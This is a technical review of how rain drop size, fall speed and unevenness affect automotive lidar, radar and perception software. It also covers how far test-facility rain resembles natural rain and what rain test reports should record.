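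*Prediction of Apparent Extinction for Optical-Transmission Through Rain* (1996) gives a method for calculating how much scattered light enters a receiver, including light scattered by more than one drop. Its predictions agreed very well with measurements in visible and infrared light. The amount of scattered light that enters depends on the equipment's design as well as the rain, so two lidars with the same wavelength can lose different amounts of signal in the same shower.

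Scattered light can also take a slightly longer route and return late. Jones and colleagues note that this spreads out the pulse, which may affect the sensor even when enough energy comes back.

### The same showers for radar

The table gives the loss for a target 100 m away at a rain rate of 50 mm/h. It includes a third imaginary shower of half-millimetre drops. The lidar figures use an efficiency of 2, so they are upper estimates. The radar figures use efficiencies from Mie theory.

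| Diameter of every drop | Lidar loss | Radar loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 35 dB | 9 dB |
| 1 mm | 9 dB | 12 dB |
| 3 mm | 1.5 dB | 2 dB |

At the same rain rate, lidar loses more signal as the drops get smaller, but radar loses the most in 1 mm drops. Replacing those with 0.5 mm drops almost quadruples the total area of the drops, but each drop removes less than a fifth as much radar signal relative to its area, so the radar loss decreases.

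A 50 mm/h shower of only half-millimetre drops is unrealistic, since it would need about 100,000 drops in each cubic metre, and natural rain at that rate always contains larger drops too. But the table shows why a single correction to the rain rate cannot make a test equally realistic for both sensors.

In *Atmospheric observations with E-band microwave links*, Fencl, Dohnal and colleagues (2020) studied whether radio links between mobile phone masts could measure rain. Newer links work at 71 to 86 gigahertz, a band that includes the frequencies of car radar, while most older links work at 15 to 40 gigahertz. At the lower frequencies, a drop's effect on the signal and its contribution to the rain rate grow with its diameter in nearly the same way, so drop size makes little difference to the signal at a given rain rate. The newer links were much more sensitive to rain, but variation in drop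 size also caused much larger errors in their measurements.

Fencl and Bareš (2020) found in *Effect of drop size distribution on rainfall retrieval* that adjusting their model to the type of rain improved estimates from the newer links. Knowing the type can therefore make up for some of the missing information about drop sizes.

Drop shape also matters for radar. Air resistance flattens large drops as they fall, so they are wider than tall. A radar whose waves vibrate vertically therefore loses less signal than one whose waves vibrate horizontally. Water temperature has an effect too, but Jones and colleagues consider it small compared with that of drop size.

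### Describing a natural mixture

A real shower contains drops of many sizes. Meteorologists usually describe the mixture with a gamma distribution:

*N*(*D*) = *N*₀ *D*^µ exp(−(3.67 + µ) *D*/*D*₀)

*N*₀ scales the total number of drops. *D*₀ is the median volume diameter, so half the water is in smaller drops and half in larger ones. The shape factor, µ, describes how the drops are spread around that median. A positive µ gives fewer very small and very large drops, and a negative µ gives more of both. The constant 3.67 matches the power of *D* in the rain rate only by coincidence.

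When µ is zero, *D*^µ equals 1 and only the exponential part remains, which gives the form of the Marshall-Palmer distribution. J. S. Marshall and W. M. Palmer published it in 1948, and it's still the usual choice when the real drop sizes are unknown. In this distribution, heavier rain has more drops and larger ones. The median is about 0.9 mm at 1 mm/h and 2.4 mm at 100 mm/h.

The median strongly affects lidar. If the rain rate and µ stay the same and the median falls from 2 mm to 1.5 mm, lidar extinction rises by about 60%. The shape matters less but is still important. With the same rain rate and median, changing µ from 2 to −2 raises extinction by about 40%, because more of the water is in small drops.

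Jones and colleagues warn that many published drop-size distributions, including Marshall and Palmer's, were designed to match weather radar echoes. Small drops contribute almost nothing to those echoes, so an error in their number made little difference for radar, but it can matter a lot for lidar.

Even so, a formula for average rain can be fairly accurate. In *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), Kilic, Hegde and colleagues compared their own calculations for a 905 nm laser with an older formula, in which extinction in decibels per kilometre is 1.45 × *R*^0.64. Earlier researchers had found that this formula came within 25% of measurements in rain. At 50 mm/h it gives a loss of about 3.5 dB for a target 100 m away, between the results for the two imaginary showers. Natural showers usually differ from each other much less than showers with drops of only one size, but a 25%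 error can still determine whether a sensor detects a faint target.

### Frontal, convective and hill rain

How rain forms affects the size of its drops. Jones and colleagues distinguish three broad types.

Frontal rain comes from large weather systems and often falls steadily over a wide area. Its shape factor is mostly positive, so its drops are relatively similar in size.

Convective rain comes from showers and thunderstorms, which form when warm air rises quickly. Its shape factor is usually between 0 and 2. Vigorous storms can produce very large drops and far fewer small ones, which is relatively good for lidar at a given rain rate, but these storms also produce the highest rain rates.

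Hill rain forms, or grows heavier, when wind pushes moist air up over high ground. It has many small drops and a negative shape factor, which make it the worst of the three types for lidar at the same rain rate. A vehicle that has performed well in lowland thunderstorms could therefore have more trouble on a hill road in rain that a weather service reports as equally heavy.

Drop sizes can also change during a storm. Ulbrich and Atlas describe storms that go from a convective stage through a transition to a stratiform stage, when the rain is more like frontal rain. In the convective stage, the median drop diameter often stays nearly constant. When it does, heavier rain has more drops of every size, in the same proportions.

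If the proportions of different drop sizes stay the same, doubling the rain rate doubles the extinction. In the average formula, drops also get larger as the rain rate rises, so doubling the rate increases extinction by only about 56%. A developer who used this formula to extend test results from 50 to 100 mm/h could underestimate a sensor's losses in a storm where the proportions stay the same.

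Jones and colleagues calculated lidar and radar attenuation for many published drop-size distributions at several fixed rain rates. Attenuation varied widely at each rate, and the spread grew between 1 and 50 mm/h. The spread was smaller at 100 mm/h only because the researchers had left out frontal and hill rain, which are unlikely to be that heavy.

At 100 mm/h, the Marshall-Palmer distribution of raindrop sizes gave an extinction coefficient of 6.4 per kilometre for lidar and 8.3 for radar. With distributions typical of showers, the coefficient ranged from 4.3 to 7.8 for lidar and from 5.9 to 10.4 for radar. For both sensors, the highest value was nearly twice the lowest, even though the rain rate and general type of rain were the same.

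*The impact of drop size distribution variability and rainfall attenuation* (Husnoo and Jones, 2023) also concludes that variation in drop size makes estimates of attenuation at 77 gigahertz significantly uncertain.

### How far the sensors reach at 100 mm/h

Jones and colleagues converted these coefficients into detection ranges. They assumed that in dry air the lidar could detect its target at up to 110 m and the radar at up to 250 m. They calculated the ranges rather than measuring them, although they describe the case as if the sensors had been tested in a rain facility and then outdoors.

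The calculation assumes that a sensor detects its target as long as the returning signal exceeds a fixed minimum. For lidar, the signal from a target at distance *L* is proportional to exp(−2*kL*)/*L*². The range in rain is the distance at which this expression falls to 1/110², its value at the maximum range in dry air.

With the Marshall-Palmer distribution, the answer is about 70 m. In dry air, a target at 70 m would return about two and a half times as much light as one at 110 m, but the rain removes enough light to cancel that difference.

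Radar waves spread out on the way to the target and on the way back, so *L*² becomes *L*⁴. The radar's range falls from 250 m to about 140 m, where rain weakens the signal by 10 dB. The lidar loses only about 4 dB at 70 m. Radar can tolerate a larger loss because its signal strengthens much faster as a target gets closer.

With the distributions typical of showers, the range is between 66 and 78 m for lidar and between 128 and 158 m for radar. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 12 m difference for lidar in less than a second and the 30 m difference for radar in about two seconds.

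Forward scattering could affect the lidar's range more than the differences between these showers. If the lidar collected all the diffracted light, *k* would be half as large and the range in the Marshall-Palmer case would be about 84 m instead of 70 m. This is a limiting case, but it shows that the calculated lidar ranges may be too short.

The radar ranges are more likely to be too long, because they don't account for water on the radar's cover and on the target. The Marshall-Palmer calculation gives a loss of about 13 dB for an echo from 175 m away in rain of 100 mm/h. The echo from that distance at Cardington lost 20 dB in slightly heavier rain mixed with some hail.

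The calculation also assumes the same rain along the whole beam, whereas natural rain can change over short distances. It doesn't show whether perception software would recognise the target. It's best used to compare kinds of rain, not to predict how far a particular sensor can detect something.

### False points from large drops

At a given rain rate, small drops weaken a lidar signal more than large ones do, but a single large drop is more likely to produce a false point. Kilic and colleagues modelled false points by placing drops at random in the laser beam and comparing the light each returned with the light from the target. When a drop's return was stronger, the simulated lidar recorded the drop instead of the target.

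In their formula, the light that a drop returns depends on the share of the beam it covers. Suppose a beam is 12 mm wide at a distance of 4 m, and a drop there reflects 2% of the light that hits it. A 3 mm drop would return about twice as much light as a dark object 50 m away that fills the beam and reflects 10%. A 1 mm drop would return only about a fifth as much as that object.

At the same rain rate, large drops are far fewer than small ones, so each beam is less likely to hit a large drop. Several small drops close together can also produce a false point, but the model leaves out this effect, so it cannot show which shower would produce more false points overall.

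Karlsson, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar*, recorded lidar data from a parked and a moving car in a Japanese rain facility. Heavier rain changed the pattern of false points but did not always increase their number. The researchers linked the change in pattern to the size of the drops and how the drops interact.

The team trained software to estimate the rain rate from these patterns. With the least certain estimates removed, the typical error was 2.4 mm/h. That is a good result, but the same facility supplied the rain for both training and testing. On a road, the same rain rate can come with different drop sizes, and the software might mistake a change in drop size for a change in rain rate. The paper cites earlier work that used the physics of scattering to estimate rain rates from lidar, with a relative error of 55% compared with a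 disdrometer.

### When a passed test is too lenient

A rain test of lidar range is too lenient if its drops are larger than those on the road. At the same rain rate, the lidar signal loses about three times as many decibels when the drops are half as wide. After a test with large drops, hill rain is an obvious case to check because it can have smaller drops.

Smaller drops make the test stricter for lidar range but may make it too lenient about false points. A lidar that detects a distant car through fine drops may still report a false point from a 3 mm drop just in front of it.

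For radar, the most harmful drops are about 1 mm wide. If most of the water in a shower is in drops close to that size, a test with mostly 3 mm drops will greatly understate the shower's effect, and a test with half-millimetre drops will understate it by about 30%. The half-millimetre test would overstate the effect of a shower of mostly 3 mm drops.

If a rain test uses the wrong drop size, changing the rain rate cannot correct it for both lidar and radar. Suppose a tester wants to reproduce the lidar loss from 1 mm drops at 50 mm/h, but the nozzles make only 0.5 mm drops. Reducing the rain rate to about 13 mm/h would give the right lidar loss, but the radar would lose about 2 dB instead of the 12 dB it would lose in the real shower.

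## Checking whether a test facility's rain resembles real rain

Testers use artificial rain because they can schedule and repeat it. At a site like Cardington, a team that needed natural rain at 50 mm/h could wait months for a few suitable minutes, and the next such shower would have different drops. For *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (2023), Li, Bamminger and colleagues took cars through seven manoeuvres under an outdoor rain plant in Austria. They ran each manoeuvre three times at each of two speeds, with the same rain setting.

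A test facility can produce the same rain every time without that rain resembling real rain. Li and colleagues describe rain by its rate, how evenly it falls, the sizes of its drops and their speeds. A facility's rain may match real rain only in its rate.

### How nozzles make rain

Most rain facilities pump water through pipes to nozzles or sprinklers. The operator changes the rain rate by opening different nozzles or changing the water pressure, and both also change the drops. Higher pressure forces more water through a nozzle but breaks it into finer drops, whereas natural rain usually has larger drops at higher rates.

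The height of the nozzles affects how fast the drops fall. Natural raindrops fall far enough for air resistance to balance their weight, so they reach a steady speed. At PAVIN, a hall in Clermont-Ferrand run by the French public agency Cerema, the nozzles are only about 2.1 m above the floor. Montalban, Reymann and colleagues (2021), who tested five lidars there, warn in *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* that the drops are unlikely to reach a steady speed.

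Large drops must fall farthest to reach their natural speed. A 3 mm drop released from rest at 2.1 m falls at roughly 4.3 metres per second when it is 1 m above the floor, about half its natural speed of 8.1 metres per second. Released from 10 m, the height of the Austrian plant, it would reach about 7.8 metres per second by the same point. A 1 mm drop gets most of the way to its natural speed even when released from 2.1 m. These figures are rough because a nozzle also gives the drops some initial speed.

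How evenly the rain falls depends on the spacing of the nozzles, the overlap between their sprays and, outdoors, the wind.

### Slow drops put more water in the air

Rain rate measures the water that reaches the ground, but a sensor has to work through the water that is still in the air. Fall speed links the two. If all the drops fall at the same speed,

*R* = *W* × *v*

where *R* is the rain rate, *W* is the volume of water in each cubic metre of air and *v* is the fall speed. Traffic works the same way. If cars slow from 100 to 50 km/h and the same number still pass under a bridge each minute, there must be twice as many cars on each kilometre of road.

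A bucket on the floor of a test facility would collect the same 50 mm/h of rain whether the drops fell at their natural speed or more slowly, but slower drops leave more water in the air. At that rate, 3 mm drops falling at their natural speed put about 1.7 grams of water in each cubic metre of air. If they fall at 4.3 metres per second, each cubic metre contains 3.2 grams, and a lidar signal loses nearly twice as many decibels.

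Small drops can also fall too slowly. With PAVIN set to 20 mm/h, Montalban and colleagues measured many drops about 0.6 mm wide that fell at around 1 metre per second. Natural drops of that size fall at about 2.5 metres per second. A lidar that fails in the hall could therefore still work in natural rain with the same rate and drop sizes.

### Settings and measured rates

ROADVIEW, an EU-funded project on automated driving in extreme weather, measured the rain at PAVIN and at CARISSMA, an outdoor test track in Ingolstadt.

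The PAVIN hall is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2.2 m high. ROADVIEW's *Test Sites* explains that the rain rate is calculated by dividing the flow of water leaving the pump, measured with a flowmeter, by the area of the rain. One litre on one square metre makes a layer 1 mm deep, so 50 mm/h over the whole floor takes about 140 litres a minute. The result is an average for the hall, so it doesn't show where the water lands, and it includes any water that runs down the walls or stays in the air as mist.

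CARISSMA has 20 rotating sprinklers. According to the project's *Rain Validation*, each delivers 6.88 litres a minute over a half-circle with a radius of 9 m. That averages about 3 mm/h, so several sprinklers have to water the same area. For heavier rain, the team placed them closer together and wetted a shorter stretch of track: 112 m at 10 mm/h, 56 m at 25 mm/h and 28 m at 50 mm/h.

The project's report *Reference Dataset of Measured Weather Characteristics* (2024) contains the calibration results. The EU's online record of the project, CORDIS's *Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather*, lists the report among the project's public documents. The table gives the averages as Xia and colleagues quote them.

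| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured average (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

Two cars that both passed a test "at 50 mm/h" could have driven through rain of about 31 mm/h at one site and 39 mm/h at the other. No single correction factor would fix this, because the error changes with the setting, and at PAVIN the rain is heavier than the setting in some cases and lighter in others.

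The measured averages are uncertain too. At CARISSMA, the team measured rain with a disdrometer and a small weather station, and by collecting water for 30 minutes and weighing it. *Rain Validation* describes the disdrometer as unsuitable for measuring the rate of artificial rain, although the team relied on it for drop sizes. Xia and colleagues don't specify which method produced the averages they quote.

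An average rain rate also doesn't show how the rain varies along the track. *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025), a set of lidar and radar recordings from CARISSMA, includes a map of the rain at the 10 mm/h setting. The rate was between 8 and 14 mm/h for the first 80 m and below 2 mm/h beyond that, a difference the researchers attribute to the wind. One of the project's targets was 109 m from the sensors, so with this distribution a laser pulse would cross nearly 30 m of almost dry air to reach it.

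CARISSMA's heaviest setting, 50 mm/h, also wets only 28 m, compared with 112 m at its lightest setting of 10 mm/h. By the average formula for natural rain at 905 nm, a lidar signal loses about 1.0 dB on the way out and back through the shorter stretch and about 1.4 dB through the longer one. The heaviest setting may therefore be an easier test of lidar range than the lightest, though the denser rain could still cause more false points.

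The ROADVIEW team left its instruments outdoors for five days and recorded 370 minutes of natural rain to compare with the artificial drops. Raisuddin and colleagues report that the artificial rain closely resembled both natural rain and the Marshall-Palmer distribution. But five days are unlikely to include much natural rain near 50 mm/h, so the comparison is weakest for the heaviest setting.

### Why lidar recovered at 120 mm/h

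In the experiment where lidar partly recovered at 120 mm/h, Montalban and colleagues placed a square metre of highly reflective material 23 m from the lidars and recorded each lidar's output for one minute at each of nine rain settings. The lidars were sheltered, so water on their windows did not affect the results.

PAVIN has three rows of nozzles, and the operators used different rows for different settings. The table gives a Velodyne VLP-32 lidar's results at four of these settings, as a percentage of its results in dry air.

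| Setting (mm/h) | Open nozzles | Drops | Points on target | Echo strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | First row | Very small, partly suspended in the air | 80% | 40% |
| 30 | Second row | Larger and faster | 100% | 80% |
| 90 | First and second rows | Numerous, about 0.5 mm wide | Under 20% | 30% |
| 120 | First and third rows | Larger again | 100% | 50% |

Between 30 and 80 mm/h, the operators kept using the second row and raised the pressure, which made the drops smaller as the rain grew heavier. At 120 mm/h, the third row seemed to run at low pressure and made larger drops.

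The physics supports the researchers' view that the nozzles explain the recovery. If the drops all fell at their natural speeds and were 0.5 mm wide at 90 mm/h and 1 mm wide at 120 mm/h, the upper estimate of the lidar's loss for a target at 23 m would be about 14 dB at the lower rate and only 5 dB at the higher rate.

The recovery varied between lidars. An Ouster and a Cepton also returned to their full number of points at 120 mm/h, although the Ouster's echoes were only a quarter as strong as in dry conditions. A Livox instead got worse, from about 70% of its points at 90 mm/h to about 30% at 120 mm/h. An AEye lidar with a wavelength of 1550 nanometres never lost more than about a fifth of its points.

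The disdrometer measured the intended rain rate only at the 30 and 120 mm/h settings, where the drops' sizes and speeds looked most natural. At 20 mm/h it counted few drops, yet several lidars recorded their highest numbers of false points, and glare in the camera images hid objects behind the targets. The likely cause is a fine mist that the disdrometer missed because it cannot detect drops smaller than 0.2 mm.

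Most of the lidars kept their target better in the more natural rain, so tests at the less natural settings may have been too strict. A test could also be too lenient if a developer reported only the run at 120 mm/h. A good result there would seem to prove that the lidar copes with extreme rain, even though the same lidar had almost lost the target at 90 mm/h.

### Rain that looks like pillars

Uneven artificial rain can also make lidars detect obstacles that wouldn't exist on a road. *LIBRE* (Carballo, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) compared ten lidars in a 200 m hall at the Japan Automobile Research Institute. Sprinklers wetted half the track, and a car carrying one lidar at a time drove through the rain at 15 to 25 km/h. Most of the lidars recorded the streams of water as vertical pillars.

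Natural rain can produce scattered false points, but it doesn't form a row of columns that stay in place. A car might brake for these columns and fail a test that it would have passed in natural rain. A developer could also teach the software to ignore them, which would improve the test result without making the car safer on the road. Carballo and colleagues conclude that weather halls need better ways of making rain. They judged the effect by looking at the lidar images and did not measure how often it would have caused errors in perception software.

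### Measuring the rain along a car's path

Xia and colleagues, most of them at Tongji University in Shanghai, published a method in June 2026 for choosing where in a facility to run a test. A vehicle driving under the nozzles passes through rain that varies from place to place, so the method rates each possible path separately.

The team worked in a single-lane facility at its drizzle setting. They measured the rain at 45 points, in nine rows of five, across an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long under a group of three nozzles. At each point, a disdrometer recorded the rain rate and sorted the drops by diameter and speed, with 32 classes for each.

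In natural rain, larger drops fall faster, so the drops form a rising band across this grid. The artificial rain formed a similar band at some points. At others, most drops were small and slow, and their speed had little to do with their diameter. The researchers suggest that the nozzles may have broken the water into too fine a spray.

The method then compares each point with natural rain. The team had recorded more than 10,000 one-minute samples over a year in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, with rates of up to 20 mm/h. The method selects the natural samples whose rain rate is within 10% or 0.1 mm/h of the point's, whichever is larger, and averages their grids. It then compares the artificial grid with this average, using a formula normally used to measure how alike two images are. The score, which would be 1 for a perfect match, drops further if the artificial rain contains combinations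 of drop size and speed that the natural samples lack, or a very different number of drops.

The points form five paths along the lane, numbered I to V from one side to the other. The researchers later added Path VI between IV and V and estimated its rain from the measurements on either side.

For each path, the method calculates an equivalent rain rate, which is the natural rain rate that the path best represents:

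*R*ₑ = Σ *wᵢRᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

*Rᵢ* is the rain rate at a point on the path, and its weight *wᵢ* is the point's realism score. For example, a path might have two points, one with 8 mm/h and a score of 0.6, the other with 16 mm/h and a score of 0.2. The simple average is 12 mm/h, but the equivalent rate is 10 mm/h because the more realistic point counts for more.

The uncertainty in this rate depends first on how much the rain varies along the path. The method increases the uncertainty if the realism scores are below a threshold. The method also gives the whole path a realism score by comparing all its points with natural rain at the equivalent rate.

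In the last step, the team placed a dummy 20 m from a lidar, counted the points on it and measured their average reflectivity. They compared the results with RainSense, a collection of 728 recordings made in natural rain with the same model of lidar and a standard dummy at the same distance. If the readings fall outside the range for natural rain at a similar rainfall rate, the method increases the uncertainty again.

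### The six paths

All six results come from the same facility setting. The third column gives the standard deviation of the rain rate along the path as a percentage of the average rate.

| Path | Simple average (mm/h) | Variation along path | Equivalent rate (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 41% | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 29% | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 33% | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
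| IV | 11.3 | 17% | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 46% | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 20% | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

The average rain rate on one path was about two and a half times that on another within the same 2.4 m wide strip. Even the driest path had far heavier rain than natural drizzle, which usually stays below 1 mm/h.

Xia and colleagues prefer Paths IV and VI because these had the steadiest rain, the least uncertain equivalent rates, and the lidar readings closest to those in natural rain. Paths II and III were nearer the centre of the spray and had the most rain but the least realistic drops, so driving down the middle of the lane would have been one of the worst choices.

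Path V had by far the most realistic drops, but the researchers rejected it because its rain varied the most and the lidar recorded many more points on the dummy than in natural rain. Path I had a similar excess of points.

"Preferred" here means the best available. Scores of 0.43 and 0.46 are well short of a perfect match, and the researchers set no passing score, so an assessor can't tell from the score alone whether a path is realistic enough. The small uncertainties also don't show how much the rain varied along a path. For Path IV, ± 0.31 mm/h describes how precisely the method estimates one representative rate, while the rain along the path typically differed from its average by about 1.9 mm/h.

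Paths IV and VI also scored best on standard measures of how evenly rain falls, which need only the rain rate at each point, so the new method didn't change the choice of path in this case. But it showed that even the steadiest rain differed considerably from natural rain, which a set of buckets could not have shown.

### Limits of the path method

The results come from one facility at one setting. The natural samples stop at 20 mm/h, so the method cannot yet score rain at 25, 50 or 100 mm/h, which testers often use. All the drop-size samples come from one city, Zhengzhou, and a path that resembles rain there may not resemble British hill rain, which has more small drops.

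The check used only lidar and one dummy 20 m away. The measured area was 7.2 m long, so most of the beam's route to the dummy lay outside it. A path that suits lidar may also not suit radar, which loses the most signal in drops about 1 mm wide. Xia and colleagues suggest adding camera and radar checks and plan to test more facilities and rain rates.

Another team would have trouble reproducing the exact numbers because the paper does not give the realism threshold or the factors by which the method increases the uncertainty.

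The researchers acknowledge that the lidar check cannot independently prove that the method works, because it is part of the calculation. A stronger test would use Path IV to predict how well a different sensor performs in natural rain at about 11.5 mm/h, then measure the sensor's actual performance in that rain.

### What a rain test report should record

Test facilities don't use a standard set of rain intensities. Li and colleagues tested at 25 and 100 mm/h, the Japanese hall offers 30, 50 and 80 mm/h, and Karlsson and colleagues used 15, 30 and 50 mm/h at another Japanese site. Labels such as "heavy rain" are even less precise. Jones and colleagues argue that defining the term requires specifying where the rain falls and for how long, as well as its intensity. An international working group is developing standard methods for testing sensors in bad weather.

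| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Rain rate | The setting, the measured rate, the measuring method and the averaging time |
| Evenness | Rates at many points along the vehicle's path and between the sensor and the target, and the length of the beam that is in rain |
| Drops | Counts by size and speed at several points, the height of the measurements, and a comparison with natural rain at the same rate |
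| Equipment | Nozzle type, height, spacing and water pressure, and any change of nozzles between settings |
| Air | Wind, and visibility across the test area, which can reveal mist that a disdrometer misses |
| Vehicle | Its path and speed, the time it spent in the rain, and whether its sensor windows were wet |
| Result | The type and distance of the target, every run at every setting, and both the number and the strength of lidar returns |

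A comparison of test rain with real rain can easily overlook how long the vehicle is exposed. Li and colleagues used data from an 80 m stretch of the Austrian plant, which a car crosses in less than six seconds at 50 km/h. Six seconds may be too short for water to build up on a sensor as it would during a long drive.

The report should also state how the testers calibrated their disdrometer. The European standard EN 18097 (Slovenian edition, SIST 2026) covers instruments that measure rain without collecting it. Laboratories test these instruments with water drops of known size and speed and place them in accuracy class A, B or C. The class does not cover outdoor performance.

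Some laboratories calibrate with metal spheres instead, as manufacturers suggest. Montopoli, Adirosi and colleagues, in *Laser disdrometer calibration*, cite a 2026 finding that water and metal spheres of the same size can give different readings. An error in measured diameter greatly affects the calculated rain rate, because a drop's volume is proportional to the cube of its diameter. If a disdrometer reads every diameter 10% too high, it overstates the volume of water by about a third.

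## Testing perception software in weather it has not seen

Developers train perception software on labelled recordings, most of which show good weather. When a car drives through rain, the software receives data unlike the examples it learned from. A difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. It can cause the software to miss a pedestrian whom a person could see in the same sensor data.

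### How a detector fails in rain

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, gives the object a label such as "car" or "person", and assigns the label a confidence score. In rain, it may miss an object, report one that isn't there, misplace the box or choose the wrong label.

Recall and precision help separate these errors. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so misses lower it. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, so false objects lower it. A badly placed box lowers both.

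Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them on real images of rain, snow, fog and night from another dataset, ACDC. The table gives the results for the most accurate detector, YOLO11m, on clear images and on 1,661 images of rain.

| Object | Recall, clear | Recall, rain | Precision, clear | Precision, rain |
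|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 76% | 74% | 85% | 76% |
| Person | 55% | 42% | 75% | 72% |
| Truck | 59% | 50% | 67% | 59% |
| Bus | 57% | 39% | 67% | 39% |

The detector found almost as many cars in rain as in clear weather, but more of the boxes it labeled "car" were wrong. Its main problem with people was failing to detect them. It missed 45% of people even in clear weather, so many of those it missed were probably far away or partly hidden.

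Researchers usually combine precision and recall into one score, called average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The score depends on the dataset and on how closely a predicted box must overlap the real object, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost 19 to 35% of their score in rain, 16 to 24% in snow and at least half at night. Faster R-CNN, an older design, lost the smallest share in rain but still scored lower there than YOLO11m because it started with a lower score.

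In fog, the detectors' scores, averaged over four types of object, fell by 3% at most. YOLO11m's score for people fell by 10%, but a better score for buses offset this drop in the average, and the fog images contained only 23 buses.

The training images came from American roads and the ACDC test images from Swiss ones, so the location changed along with the weather. Mahin and colleagues give no clear-weather score for the Swiss roads. Some of the loss, perhaps especially for buses, may come from unfamiliar vehicles and streets.

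Relaxing the required overlap between a detector's box and the real car shows how often the detector finds a car but misplaces the box. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, trained a lidar detector on clear-weather recordings and tested it on real snow in Canada. It scored 6.8 for cars when the required overlap was 70%, and 14.9 when it was 50%. A version trained on Canadian snow scored 47.9 and 53.8. The looser rule more than doubled the first detector's score but raised the second's by only about an eighth, so the first detector misplaced the box for a much larger share of the cars it found.

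A detector's confidence can rise or fall when it mislabels an object. In *GSRAIN*, one detector mistook a truck for a car with rising confidence. A newer detector, YOLO26n, first labeled the same truck correctly, but its confidence fell from 0.63 to 0.41 as the simulated rain grew heavier, and at 8.5 mm/h it also switched to "car". A safeguard based on low confidence might have caught YOLO26n's error.

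### How people and software recognise degraded images

People can recognise a car through a blurred windscreen because they can still see its overall shape. Many image-recognition networks depend more on fine detail and edges, which blur removes first.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares networks with people on blurred images. As the blur increased, a standard network's accuracy dropped sharply, while people's declined gradually. A second network, whose training imitated how human sight develops from infancy, roughly matched the human results, so training explains at least part of the difference. This network also performed better on images altered to show rain or snow, but the paper cites human data only for blur.

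*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), cited in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), found that networks trained on one kind of image noise did better than people on that noise but very badly on other kinds. For example, some networks learned to cope with noise that turns scattered pixels black or white, but not with noise that slightly changes the brightness of every pixel, though both kinds just look grainy to a person.

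Suppose one shower has many small drops, which lower the contrast of the whole image, and another has fewer, larger drops, which leave bright streaks. A driver might call both "steady rain" and drive the same way in each. A detector trained only on the first shower has learned to handle low contrast, but not to ignore the edges that the streaks add in the second. *Challenges of YOLO Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain* (2023) points out that wind can also change how rain looks, even when the rate of rainfall stays the same.

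*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) gives some evidence for this from computer-generated weather. Fog affected object detectors in proportion to distance, but rain affected them erratically. The researchers also tested software that labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. Its accuracy fell by almost 60% in strong rain, although the rain could seem to change the images very little. Someone who judges the rain in test images to be mild may therefore underestimate how hard the images are for the software.

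With lidar, a person can't make even that rough judgement, because its light is invisible.

### Snow and clear weather on the same roads

To isolate the effect of weather, researchers need the same car, sensors and roads in good and bad conditions. Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025), in *How Hard is Snow?*, came close to this in and around Waterloo, Ontario. They started with CADC, a public dataset of 74 snowy drives recorded on three days. The same car had made more than 400 recordings in clear weather during the same period, and the team chose the best match for each snowy drive. They couldn't find a close match for 21 of the snowy drives, so they used recordings from similar places, such as another car park.

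A lidar detector trained on the clear drives scored 73.5 for cars in clear weather and 64.2 in snow. That loss of about 9 points is a better estimate of snow's effect on a detector than a comparison between two countries would give, although traffic also differed between the drives.

*Beyond the Snowflakes* found that its five lidar detectors became more accurate as snowfall increased, including on CADC. It compared heavier snow with lighter snow, while Tang and colleagues compared snow with clear weather, so the two results may not conflict. In the heavier snow, the detectors missed fewer cars, probably because settled snow added lidar points. They still reported false objects, mostly in background clutter.

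Accuracy rose with snowfall even after the researchers filtered out the falling flakes. The number of points on a car best predicted whether a detector would find it on CADC, while on the other dataset the number of points and distance were the best predictors. Snowfall intensity hardly mattered. If a developer reports only a good score for "heavy snow", that score might reflect snow-covered cars, and it isn't yet known whether detection improves for pedestrians too.

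### Labelled weather and measured weather

Most driving datasets can't show what kinds of rain they cover, because their makers labelled the weather instead of measuring it. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) compares seven public lidar datasets. Three give only a weather type, such as "rain" or "light snow", and one marks which lidar points are snow. Only two include measurements from a weather station. One of those two datasets comes from a test hall, and the other comes partly from one. The survey's table lists no weather information for the seventh.

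Newer datasets often have the same limitation. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a dataset designed as a controlled benchmark, with 25 combinations of route, weather and light. The dataset's weather categories are fog, rain and snow.

People can label the weather from a recording's images long after the drive, but measuring rain requires an instrument close to the car at the time. When Yang's team wanted to use Waymo's public recordings to simulate rain, they had to sort the recordings by hand into clear, wet ground, light rain and heavy rain.

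A weather label also doesn't indicate how clear the sensor data is. K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings from 58 drives, includes weather labels. *RAF* (2026), which presents a method for combining data from the three sensors, regrouped the drives by the state of the camera image. The image was clear in 21 drives, partly hidden by the weather in 28, and showed no objects in 9.

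If a dataset's makers drive in whatever rain happens to fall, most of the rain they record will probably be light, as it was on average at Cardington. A detector could therefore score well in "rain" without ever being tested in a heavy shower, and an assessor could not tell this from the label.

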